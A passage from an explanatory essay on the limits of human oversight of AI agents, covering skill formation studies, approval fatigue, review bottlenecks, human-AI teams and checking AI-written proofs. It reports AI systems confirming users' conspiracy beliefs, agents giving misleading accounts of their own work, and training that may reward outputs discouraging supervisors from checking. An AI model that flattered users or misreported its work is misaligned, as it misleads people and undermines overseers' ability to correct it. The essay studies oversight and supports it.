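Bainbridge's later generations of operators never ran the plant by hand, and their closest equivalents today are people who learn a task with AI already there to do it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment with 52 programmers, most of whom had at least four years' experience. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. One task was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran. Half the programmers had a chat assistant that could write the complete, correct solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without AI.

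In Shen and Tamkin's study at Anthropic, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to the company's summary. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill that someone supervising a coding agent needs most. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

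How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they worked. The groups that handed over the coding, or relied on the assistant to fix their errors, averaged between 24% and 39% on the quiz. The groups that asked for explanations, or had the assistant write the code and then made sure they understood it, averaged between 65% and 86%. But each group was small, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been more interested in learning.

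The experiment covers less than an hour of learning and a quiz straight afterwards, so it doesn't show what people would know after six months on the job. It also measures people's failure to gain new skills rather than the loss of skills they already had. Its assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, responded only when asked. Today's agents can do the whole task unprompted, which probably makes handing over the coding more tempting.

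Other experiments found different average effects of AI help on skill, but most suggest that people do better to ask for hints or explanations than for finished work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several of them. In trials with 1,222 participants in total, AI help improved people's results at the time but lowered their later unaided results by about 0.4 standard deviations, mainly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. An experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants found instead that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain was still there a week later. The participants who had asked for explanations gained most, and those who had used the assistant to write text lost their gains when they no longer had it.

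Evidence from people who chose whether to use AI is weaker. In the logic-puzzle study *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, against 3.86 for people who had not, but weaker players may have been more likely to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a real change across cohorts in how learners practise. The change is consistent with AI use, but the paper's tests don't establish that AI caused it.

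For premise 1, this means a company should worry more about its next purchasing manager than about its current one. The current manager knows what a bad steel contract looks like and may recover her skill with practice. Her successor may have only ever approved finished contracts, and people learned least when they used AI in a similar way.

### When tired approvals become training data

Mitchell and colleagues think that poor oversight could also make AI systems harder to oversee. Developers commonly train these systems on human feedback and often judge agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users reject their work. Suppose the manager is tired and approves a contract because the agent's summary sounds confident. If the developer counts her approval as a success, training may push the next version toward confident summaries that are quick to skim, giving her even less reason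 to look at the contract. This could happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers reward approval that no longer means someone has checked the work.

Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" feedback loop, and some parts of it have much better support than others:

| Step in the loop | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Supervising AI wears down attention and skill | Partly measured, with mixed results on skill |
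| Worn-down supervisors approve more bad work | Partly measured: people mistake fluent text and citations for accuracy, but this doesn't show what fatigue adds |
| Developers use people's approval to train and judge systems | Common practice |
| Training then favours outputs that discourage checking | Conjecture for agents, with some support from chatbots |
| These outputs wear supervisors down further | Conjecture |

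Some of the evidence from chatbots comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used an AI model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. The study looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, or in which a user handed moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. In some cases Claude confirmed a user's belief that he was the target of a conspiracy. In others it wrote romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them, and users appeared to send them word for word.

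Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them in 0.048% of conversations, and that they had taken actions they regretted in 0.018%. They think the true numbers are higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not go back and tell it.

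Sharma and colleagues found that when users rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. They also tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people would prefer and is used to guide training. It sometimes chose the riskier answer, even though its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones.

This shows that people can reward outputs that are bad for their judgment, but it doesn't show an agent learning to exploit a tired supervisor. Most of the users weren't supervising anything, and about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were risky, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, where people use agents most. Among conversations that users rated, the share that were risky also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but different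 people may have started giving ratings.

They did not measure skill either. They point out that people can lose a skill without losing power, since a sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where she wants to go with GPS. Losing a skill matters if someone needs it to see what is happening or to act on their own values. The manager's ability to judge a contract is such a skill, at least while the company relies on her to stop the agents.

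Developers also increasingly train their systems on feedback from other AI systems. Mitchell and colleagues see this as one more reason not to rely on human feedback to correct AI. But it would weaken the loop they describe, because the less a developer learns from human approvals, the less harm approvals from tired reviewers can do. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend having someone independently check a sample of approved work before the developer counts the approvals as successes.

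### Whether people will adapt

One objection is that people adapt to new tools. They learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, and they may learn the same about agents. If so, companies that redesign everything around the present difficulties would be solving a temporary problem.

Mitchell and colleagues give three replies. The first is that an agent takes actions for a person to authorise, and following its many-step plan as it unfolds is much harder than judging a page returned by a search engine. The second is that people already report losing focus and skill, and a study of brain activity found weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. The third is that agents are improving faster than people can adjust to them, and better reasoning can make some errors more common, such as calls to software tools that don't exist.

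The reports of lost focus are the weakest of these, because someone who expects people to adapt would also predict early difficulty. Brain activity during essay writing is also weak evidence of whether a person can supervise an agent. The comparison with search engines is better, and Bainbridge's account of learning strengthens it. People learn how a system behaves by acting and seeing the result. Someone who follows a bad search result often finds out within a minute, when the shop turns out to be closed. The manager who approves a steel contract at 2% above the best available price may never find out. She will still adapt, but because she sees a long run of contracts that seemed fine, the sensible adaptation is to check less.

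People therefore seem most likely to adapt where mistakes show up quickly. Programmers whose code crashes will learn when to distrust an agent sooner than people whose agents' mistakes stay hidden for years.

### Remedies, and which of them have evidence

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty remedies, some for agent developers and some for the organisations that use agents. They don't test any of them, and they expect organisations to need several at once. Researchers have tried some of the ideas elsewhere, mostly on tasks other than supervising agents.

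One remedy is to have the supervisor record her own view before she sees the system's. If the manager first writes down what she would pay for the steel, she can't simply drift toward the agent's figure, and the company gets a record of how often they disagree. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people, the computer scientists Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared ordinary AI explanations with three designs that made people think for themselves, one of which asked for a decision before showing the AI's suggestion. As a group, these designs made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that lets its staff choose the software may end up without them. The remedy also takes time, because the supervisor has to do some of the work herself.

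Organisations can also plant errors to see whether the supervisor catches them. If she misses a fake contract with an absurd delivery clause, her employer knows she needs a break or more training. Research on visual search gives some reason to think that practice with planted errors would help. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), found that people miss many more targets when targets are rare, and that short training sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback help them keep looking properly afterwards. The supervisor of a good purchasing agent is also looking for something rare, because the agent makes few bad contracts.

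Bainbridge, however, warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Telling the manager that some of the errors are tests should reduce this problem, since she would know not to blame the agent for them. Someone must also make sure that the company never signs the fake contracts.

Another remedy is to limit how long people supervise, through breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks. The old experiments on attention support this for people watching a display where little happens, but they are less useful for someone who spends the day reading contracts.

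Rotating between aided and unaided work is also supposed to protect skill, but the Polish study is a problem for supporters of this remedy. After the AI arrived, the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, which is close to what the remedy prescribes and much more than most employers would tolerate. If the fall in detection was a real loss of skill, that practice didn't prevent it. If the fall had some other cause, the best-known evidence that doctors need the remedy is much weaker. The Norwegian results fit better with a longer spell without AI, but that trial didn't compare schedules, so it can't show how much practice is enough.

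Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Some operators evidently wanted to run it by hand, since she knew of an automated plant where managers had to stay through the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. Nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended that training should teach general problem-solving strategies.

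Mitchell and colleagues would also monitor the supervisors themselves. If a manager spends less and less time on each contract but approves just as many as before, she may have stopped reading them. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, that employers could use the data to judge performance, and that people who know they are being monitored may learn to look busy. For example, a manager could leave each contract open for four minutes while she answers her email.

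Regular practice seems the most natural remedy for lost skill, but it gets harder to justify as automation improves. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Suppose the manager negotiates two steel contracts a week herself to stay in practice. If the agents' prices are 1% better than hers, this costs the company 1% of those two contracts. If their prices are 5% better, it costs five times as much, and by then she may not have had to step in for a year.

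## How speed and volume limit human approval

A supervisor who pays perfect attention and has lost none of her skill can still be too slow, just as a driver with good brakes still hits a wall if he sees it too late. Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960) that machines do some things far faster than people, and that for this reason alone "our effective control of our machines may be nullified".

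Wiener warned that even if people could eventually understand everything a machine does, they might not understand it until long after the machine had finished. Many people at the time believed that nothing could come out of a machine except what someone had put in, and that people could therefore always step in and change its course. In Wiener's counterexample, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have stopped the factory at any point in that time, but he didn't know he needed to.

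Arthur Samuel, an IBM computer scientist who had written a program that learned to play checkers, replied in *Science* that September. Wiener had used IBM's checkers machines as evidence because they could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Samuel answered that a machine has no will. In extracts from the reply in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he attributes a machine's apparent intentions to its programmer, "as specified in advance", or to rules the programmer laid down.

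This is a good answer to the fear that machines will form purposes of their own. It doesn't help with speed, because a program without a will can still finish before anyone understands what it is doing. Samuel never came to agree with Wiener. In draft comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) wrote that computers were a million times faster than the brain, but still called Wiener's later worries an "almost paranoid obsession".

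### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault that lasted about 45 minutes. According to a 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had copied new software to only seven of the eight servers that sent out the firm's orders. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using years before, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched it on. The old function no longer detected when a customer's order had been filled, so it kept trading. It made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, or about 1,500 trades a second.

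Both men could have cited the case to support their views. As Samuel would have expected, the program had no will and followed instructions that people had written and then forgotten. But it also acted faster than those people could respond. Knight's staff had the authority and the means to shut the servers down, but they didn't understand the fault. An internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned an error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't generally read them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old function there as well. The firm lost about $10 million on average for each minute they spent searching for the fault.

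Nobody could have approved those trades one at a time. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites Knight as an unsurprising result of high-speed trading, since no firm can do it profitably with many people involved in its decisions. When something goes wrong, the remaining people have to find the problem while the losses grow.

### How review caps the gain from faster machines

The essay relies on Amdahl's law. In 1967, the computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a job that they can share, and the same limit applies when a person does the slow part.

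Suppose a task takes one unit of time, and human review takes a share *h* of it. AI does everything else *s* times faster, so the rest of the task shrinks from 1 − *h* to (1 − *h*)/*s*. Review still takes *h*. Dividing the old time by the new gives the total speed-up:

speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

As the AI gets faster, the time it takes shrinks toward zero, and the overall speed-up approaches a limit of 1/*h*, where *h* is the fraction of the original time taken by the person. If a person accounts for half the time a trading decision takes, improving the software can at most double the speed of the decision.

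Suppose a steel contract used to take ten hours, including one for the manager's review. If AI does the other nine hours of work 100 times faster, that work takes about 5.4 minutes. With her review, the contract takes about 65 minutes, which is about nine times faster than before. A rival that uses the same AI but skips review finishes in 5.4 minutes, about 12 times faster than she does.

Better AI widens this gap. If it becomes 1,000 times faster than people, the manager saves another five minutes per contract, but her rival goes from being 12 times as fast as she is to 112 times as fast. In general, the rival is faster by a factor of 1 + *hs*/(1 − *h*), which grows without limit as *s* rises. Such a lead matters more in share trading than in buying steel for delivery in March, and how firms respond to it depends on how hard they compete.

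*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) gives a real example of the cap. A participant in a study of software developers drafted a 90-page document in 20 minutes and finished it, including review, in two days instead of two weeks. This is one person's own account. Drafting took about 2% of the two working days, so an AI that drafted instantly would save only those 20 minutes.

A reviewer could work faster by reading an AI summary instead of a full contract, but she would then depend on the system she is checking. A direct link between her brain and the computer would shorten only the time she spends taking in information, since she would still have to think about it.

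Hiring more reviewers lets a company approve more contracts, since ten managers can review ten contracts at once. Amdahl's law still limits how fast one contract gets through, so the extra reviewers won't reduce delay much unless several people can usefully split up a single contract.

### How much one person can watch

As the number of actions grows, approving them soon fills a person's day. If the purchasing agents take 500 actions a day and the manager spends 30 seconds on each, she spends four hours and ten minutes approving them. At 1,000 actions, approvals take her whole working day, and 30 seconds is hardly enough to find out what most actions are for.

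Some automated systems make decisions far faster than people could approve them. Emre Kazim, in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It’s time for AI to oversee AI* (2026), writes that one fraud-detection model may assess millions of transactions an hour. At 30 seconds each, reviewing just one million in an hour would take more than 8,000 people. Kazim is plainly right that human review is hopeless for systems like this one, though he also has a business reason to say so, because he runs a company that sells software for overseeing AI.

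When agents work for longer stretches, the number one person can handle depends on how long each can run alone and how long each check takes. The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who studied teams of robots in the early 2000s, called this number the *fan-out*. If an agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, the person has time for four others before the first needs attention again, so the fan-out is five. The DeepSeek team estimated that one person can keep track of three to five agents, which puts this example at the top of their range.

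If the agent gets ten times faster and does the same work in two minutes, but checking it still takes five, the person can barely keep up with one agent. As agents get faster, she can supervise fewer of them unless she checks their work less often or less thoroughly.

People already run more agents than this. More than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers have at least 16 going at once. A researcher who gives each of 16 agents five minutes of attention in turn needs agents that can run alone for 75 minutes. Current systems can do that, but anyone who works this way is reviewing finished stretches of work, not approving each step. The DeepSeek and OpenAI figures count agents but don't measure how well people supervise them.

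### What happened to code review at one company

Software companies are useful for seeing what happens when output outgrows review, because they keep records of both. Programmers propose changes to a company's code in *pull requests*, which a colleague usually reviews before the changes go in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

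The company reached its target after ten months. Monthly pull requests per developer rose from about 21 to 44, and total volume grew 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
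| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares understate the change because the total volume tripled. The part that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so roughly nine times as many code changes went unreviewed as before. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved about twice as many as before. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention to give and to have approved the additional work with little scrutiny.

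Review also became slower. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than others by the same developer in the same month, after adjustment for size. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. According to He and colleagues, the company kept pace by routing work around human review rather than by reviewing faster.

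None of this did obvious damage. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, a common sign of a problem, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or human review may never have prevented many mistakes. A defender of automation could fairly take this as evidence that the company had been using its engineers' time on a formality.

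But these measures capture only problems that someone notices and fixes soon. The study had no data on outages or on how hard the code had become to maintain, and it rules out only a sudden drop in quality. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects. The more worrying result for premise 1 of the step-back argument is that people at the company now read much less of the code it runs on. If the AI reviewers began to miss a certain kind of mistake, fewer people would be in a position to notice it.

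### Approving only what matters

The best reply to this arithmetic is that people don't need to approve every step. The company can let agents request quotes and compare prices by themselves, and require approval only for actions that are consequential or hard to undo, such as signing a contract or deleting a supplier's records. He and colleagues similarly recommend deciding in advance which code changes may go in without human review.

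If only 5% of the 500 daily actions need approval, the manager has 25 to consider and can spend ten minutes on each in the same four hours and ten minutes. Her company also loses much less speed. If only one steel contract in 20 needs the hour of review, the average contract takes 0.14 hours, and a rival with no review is about 1.6 times as fast instead of 12 times, a gap many companies could accept.

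Requiring approval for only some steps saves less time when an agent does a long job, because a single step awaiting approval can hold up every step that depends on it. In a job of 20 steps, each with an independent 5% chance of needing approval, the agent will wait for a person at least once about 64% of the time.

Selective approval also requires knowing in advance which actions are consequential. This is easy for some actions, such as paying money, signing and deleting, because a rule can cover them by type, whatever their purpose.

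Other actions matter only in combination. Each of Knight's 4 million trades was a small order of the kind the firm sent all day, so none would have looked worth a person's time. A rule that examined them one by one would have let them all through. A limit on the total could have stopped them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that would halt trading, and the firm ended up with positions worth billions. Such a limit works at the machine's speed, and a person only has to set it beforehand, which puts her over the loop.

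Some actions also go unlisted because nobody thought of them. Mitchell and colleagues observe that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so no one can write down in advance every sequence of actions or every way it could fail. The same change by an agent to a delivery address in a shared file may correct a typing error or send 40 tonnes of steel to the wrong port, depending on the context.

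An agent could judge for itself which of its actions need human approval, but agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they have done, and one that has misunderstood its task will probably misjudge the stakes too. Kazim proposes a separate AI system that monitors the agent, with thresholds set by people for when the agent may continue, must ask or must halt. This is better than self-assessment, but the monitor still makes mistakes, and adjusting it to interrupt less often when there is no need tends to make it miss more actions that it should have stopped.

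Suppose that 5 of the 500 daily actions would do serious harm, and that the filter holds back 90% of those along with 4% of the harmless ones. The manager then gets about 24 actions a day, of which four or five are harmful. This is a much better task than looking for five in 500, because people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are common. But one harmful action still gets past the filter every two days. To cut that to one a month, the filter may have to hold back 30% of the harmless actions, which would leave her more than 150 actions a day to review and about a minute and a half for each. These figures are invented, but with any imperfect filter, letting fewer harmful actions through means sending her more harmless ones.

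Another approach is to make actions reversible, which engineers can sometimes do even when they can't slow the actions down. Wiener warned about actions that are both fast and irrevocable. A company could have its agents move files to an archive instead of deleting them, or write a 24-hour right of cancellation into its contracts. The manager would then have a day to find the bad steel deal rather than a few seconds. Suppliers would presumably charge for this right, and a trading firm couldn't get it at any price, because its counterparties would also cancel whenever the market moved against them.

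A company can tell its AI agents to stop and ask before doing anything its rules don't cover. This cautious default works well while agents mostly do familiar things. But companies buy agents partly to find solutions that nobody listed, and the better agents get at this, the more often they will have to stop and ask.

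## What a person adds when the machine judges better

Suppose an agent does stop to ask a manager to approve a steel contract. She has all afternoon, every document, and the skill she has kept by negotiating two contracts a week herself. But the agent judges steel contracts better than she does, so when they disagree, she is probably wrong.

She could still be useful in two ways. Combining her judgment with the agent's might give better results than the agent gets alone. Or she might be able to check work she couldn't have done, as a diner can tell that a soup is too salty without knowing how to make it. Premise 1 of the step-back argument depends more on her ability to check than on better results, because a person can notice that something has gone wrong without improving the ordinary decisions. But researchers have measured the results of teamwork far more often, and chess players have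 been experimenting with it since the 1990s.

### Chess teams and the cyborg period

In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, in which both players could consult a computer. He drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. Because the computers did the calculating for both players, Kasparov lost one of his main advantages. In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov credited their method of working with the machines, and many people have since told the story as a hopeful one about working with AI.

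*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes what came next. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players who weren't even grandmasters were letting programs do most of the work and choosing among the suggested moves. From about 2007, teams increasingly won because a person on the other side had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. The main job left for people was preparing openings.

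Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, sees a general pattern here, which he and Rose Hadshar describe in *Cyborg Periods* (2023). In a field's *human period*, people clearly outperform AI. In its *cyborg period*, people and AI have different strengths, and a team of both beats either one alone. In its *AI period*, the human contribution is "negligible to negative". Fields go through these periods at different times, and some may skip the cyborg period or never reach the AI period. At the time, they placed chess and Go in the AI period, programming and trading in the cyborg period, and high-level decisions in organisations in the human period. They think the cyborg period could be pivotal even if it is short, because people with AI have more power during it than they had before, and afterwards it may be too late to change course.

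A reader commenting on *Cyborg Periods* proposed telling the periods apart by how someone would best spend $1,000 on a project. In the human period, they would spend it all on people, and in the cyborg period they would split it between people and computing. In the AI period, they would spend it all on computing, because moving even one dollar to people would make the result worse.

Adding a person could make the team's decisions worse. The team can ignore all her advice, but to ignore only the bad advice, it has to recognise it. If her advice is worse than the machine's 999 times out of 1,000, somebody has to pick out the one exception.

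Chess engines alone may not have overtaken human-engine teams in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use engines. Some readers of the essay doubted that they had. Another replied that the evidence for teams was old, and that extra computing hardware could probably replace whatever the person still contributes. The dispute is hard to resolve because top players now draw nearly all their correspondence games. If both sides play almost perfectly, someone who slightly improves the engine's moves gets the same half point as someone who copies them. Copying the engine does no harm, so the teams that lost to misclicks and bad overrides show that people can do harm when they try to help.

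### What experiments on teams found

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

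When people outperformed the AI, adding the AI improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations over people alone, and when the AI outperformed people, adding people reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. On average, teams performed worse than the better of the two alone when they made decisions, and better when they created something, such as a text or an image. But only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creating things, and the average gain there was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

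Two of the pooled experiments show the pattern clearly, and a later trial with doctors resembles the second:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnosing written medical cases | 75% | 90% | 82–85% |

The doctors took part in *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a trial by Everett and colleagues with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each assessed a case independently, and the AI then wrote a comparison of the two assessments. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first. Both scores were lower than the AI's 90%, but not significantly, so the trial gives no sign that the clinicians improved on the AI's results and doesn't prove that they harmed them.

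Ethan Goh and colleagues got a similar result in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), where 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in five written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without, and took about two minutes longer per case. The doctors with GPT-4 scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, although the trial was too small to rule out a difference of several points either way.

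Members of the public did much worse as partners. Andrew Bean and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain and asked them what might be wrong. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used whatever method they normally would. Some users didn't tell the model about important symptoms, and others didn't pick the right answer from those it gave them.

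Written cases are unfair to doctors, because somebody has already examined the patient and written down what matters, and the answers have no consequences. The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in real breast cancer screening with nearly 106,000 women. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. In the AI group, software scored each one for risk, and only one radiologist read the low-risk images. Screening with AI cut the reading workload by 44% and found 29% more cancers. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, showed that the rate of cancers appearing between screenings was no higher than with the usual two readers (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76).

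For most women, then, the second radiologist wasn't needed. The trial had no group without any radiologist, so it couldn't measure what the remaining one adds, which a health service would want to know before removing that radiologist too.

AI has improved since most of these experiments and now outperforms people on more tasks. If the pattern in the meta-analysis still holds, adding a person will also lower the average result on more tasks. But averages over ordinary cases are weak evidence about the rare case in which a person has to stop something.

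### When overruling helps

A person who judges worse than the machine overall can still improve its results. Suppose the manager and the agent each decide whether to accept the same 100 contracts. The agent gets 90 right and the manager gets 80. If she overruled it every time they disagreed, the company would get only 80 right.

Suppose she overrules only ten decisions and is right on four of them. When she and the agent disagree on a yes-or-no decision, one of them must be right, so she corrects four mistakes and introduces six. The company ends up with 88 right decisions. If she overrules only the five decisions she feels surest about and is right on four, it ends up with 93. In general, if she overrules *k* decisions and is right on a share *p* of them, the number of right decisions changes by *k*(2*p* − 1). To raise the total, she has to be right more often than the agent on the cases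 she overrules, and her accuracy on the rest doesn't matter.

This condition changes when some mistakes cost more than others. If refusing a good contract costs the company $5,000 and accepting a bad one costs $200,000, she should refuse whenever she has more than a one-in-41 chance of being right. Most of her refusals can be wrong and still save the company money overall, as long as each wrong refusal costs little. This is probably the best argument for letting a person stop the machine even when she judges worse than it does.

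The most obvious source for the manager's confidence is information that the agent lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula may reliably predict that a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Meehl also warned that people think they have found such exceptions far too often. The manager should overrule the agent if a friend at the mill has told her about a strike, but probably not if the deal merely feels wrong.

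Most people seem to be bad at judging when to overrule an algorithm. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), studied American judges who could override an algorithm's advice on whether to release defendants before trial. When the judges overrode it, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

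An employer would want only people from the second group, but it would need to know who they are. A purchasing department can't easily find out, because a contract that the manager refuses leaves no record of how it would have turned out. The department could sign a random sample of the refused contracts to see how they turn out, if it can afford the losses from the bad ones.

Another option is to divide the decisions between the person and the AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists didn't weigh AI predictions properly against their own, and concluded that it would usually be better to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI. The manager might take every contract with a new supplier, where the agent has little information, and leave the rest to the agent.

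All of this relies on the agent's record. If a software update makes the agent ignore delivery dates, last year's 90% record no longer applies, and a manager who has sensibly learned to defer to it will keep deferring when she shouldn't. To notice the change, she needs to examine the work itself.

### Why checking can be easier than doing

Some answers are hard to find but easy to confirm. Few people could say which two numbers above 1 multiply to give 8,051, but anyone with a pencil can check that 83 × 97 does. The difference in effort grows quickly with the size of the number. In 2020, researchers factored a 250-digit number using computing time equal to about 2,700 years on a single processor core. A laptop can confirm the result in a fraction of a second by multiplying the two factors.

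The person checking the factors doesn't need to know how they were found. Multiplying them would be enough even if they came from a superhuman AI that the manager had every reason to distrust. When work can be checked without knowing how it was done, a large capability gap doesn't prevent oversight.

In much work, only some parts are easy to check. The manager can confirm that the agent's steel contract has the right price and quantity. But to confirm that no other mill would have sold for less, she would have to ask the other mills, repeating the agent's work. In general, it is harder to confirm that something doesn't exist, such as a better offer or a hidden flaw, than to confirm that something exists when someone shows it to you.

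Mathematicians face a version of this problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of unsolved problems whose solutions a computer could check. Epoch AI chose such problems because judging an ordinary written proof is laborious, experts make mistakes, and AI judges aren't reliable enough on advanced material. The pilot set leans toward combinatorics and number theory because Epoch AI happened to find most of the computer-checkable problems in those fields.

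A group of mathematicians set ten research-level problems in a challenge called First Proof, and OpenAI attempted all of them with an internal model. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without experts. Experts then judged at least five of the ten attempts likely to be correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. They also found that one attempt OpenAI had been confident in was wrong.

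### 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians can avoid some of this work by using a proof checker such as Lean, a programming language for writing a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. A small program at Lean's core checks whether the proof establishes the theorem as written, regardless of who wrote the proof or how long it is. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results that had been open for at least a decade, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

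Two months later, OpenAI released far more work with far less checking. On 6 October, it announced 722 manuscripts of results from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, covering 372 groups of related problems. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

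Within a day of releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a single sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also corrected 14 others. Accounts differ on who caught the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays the company's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts.

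Only three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, but people hadn't checked most of the others, so the low number is weak evidence that the rest are correct. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results without a Lean proof.

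The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's paid service. If an expert needed a week to check each of 400 unchecked manuscripts, checking them all would take one person about eight years of work. Mathematicians could share the work, but only a few people may be competent to judge any one manuscript, and some manuscripts are hard even for them to follow. The mathematician Melissa Lee wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the one about his favourite problem.

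Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That seems right, since a proof checker catches sign errors, and readers could have spent their limited time on questions a checker can't settle.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

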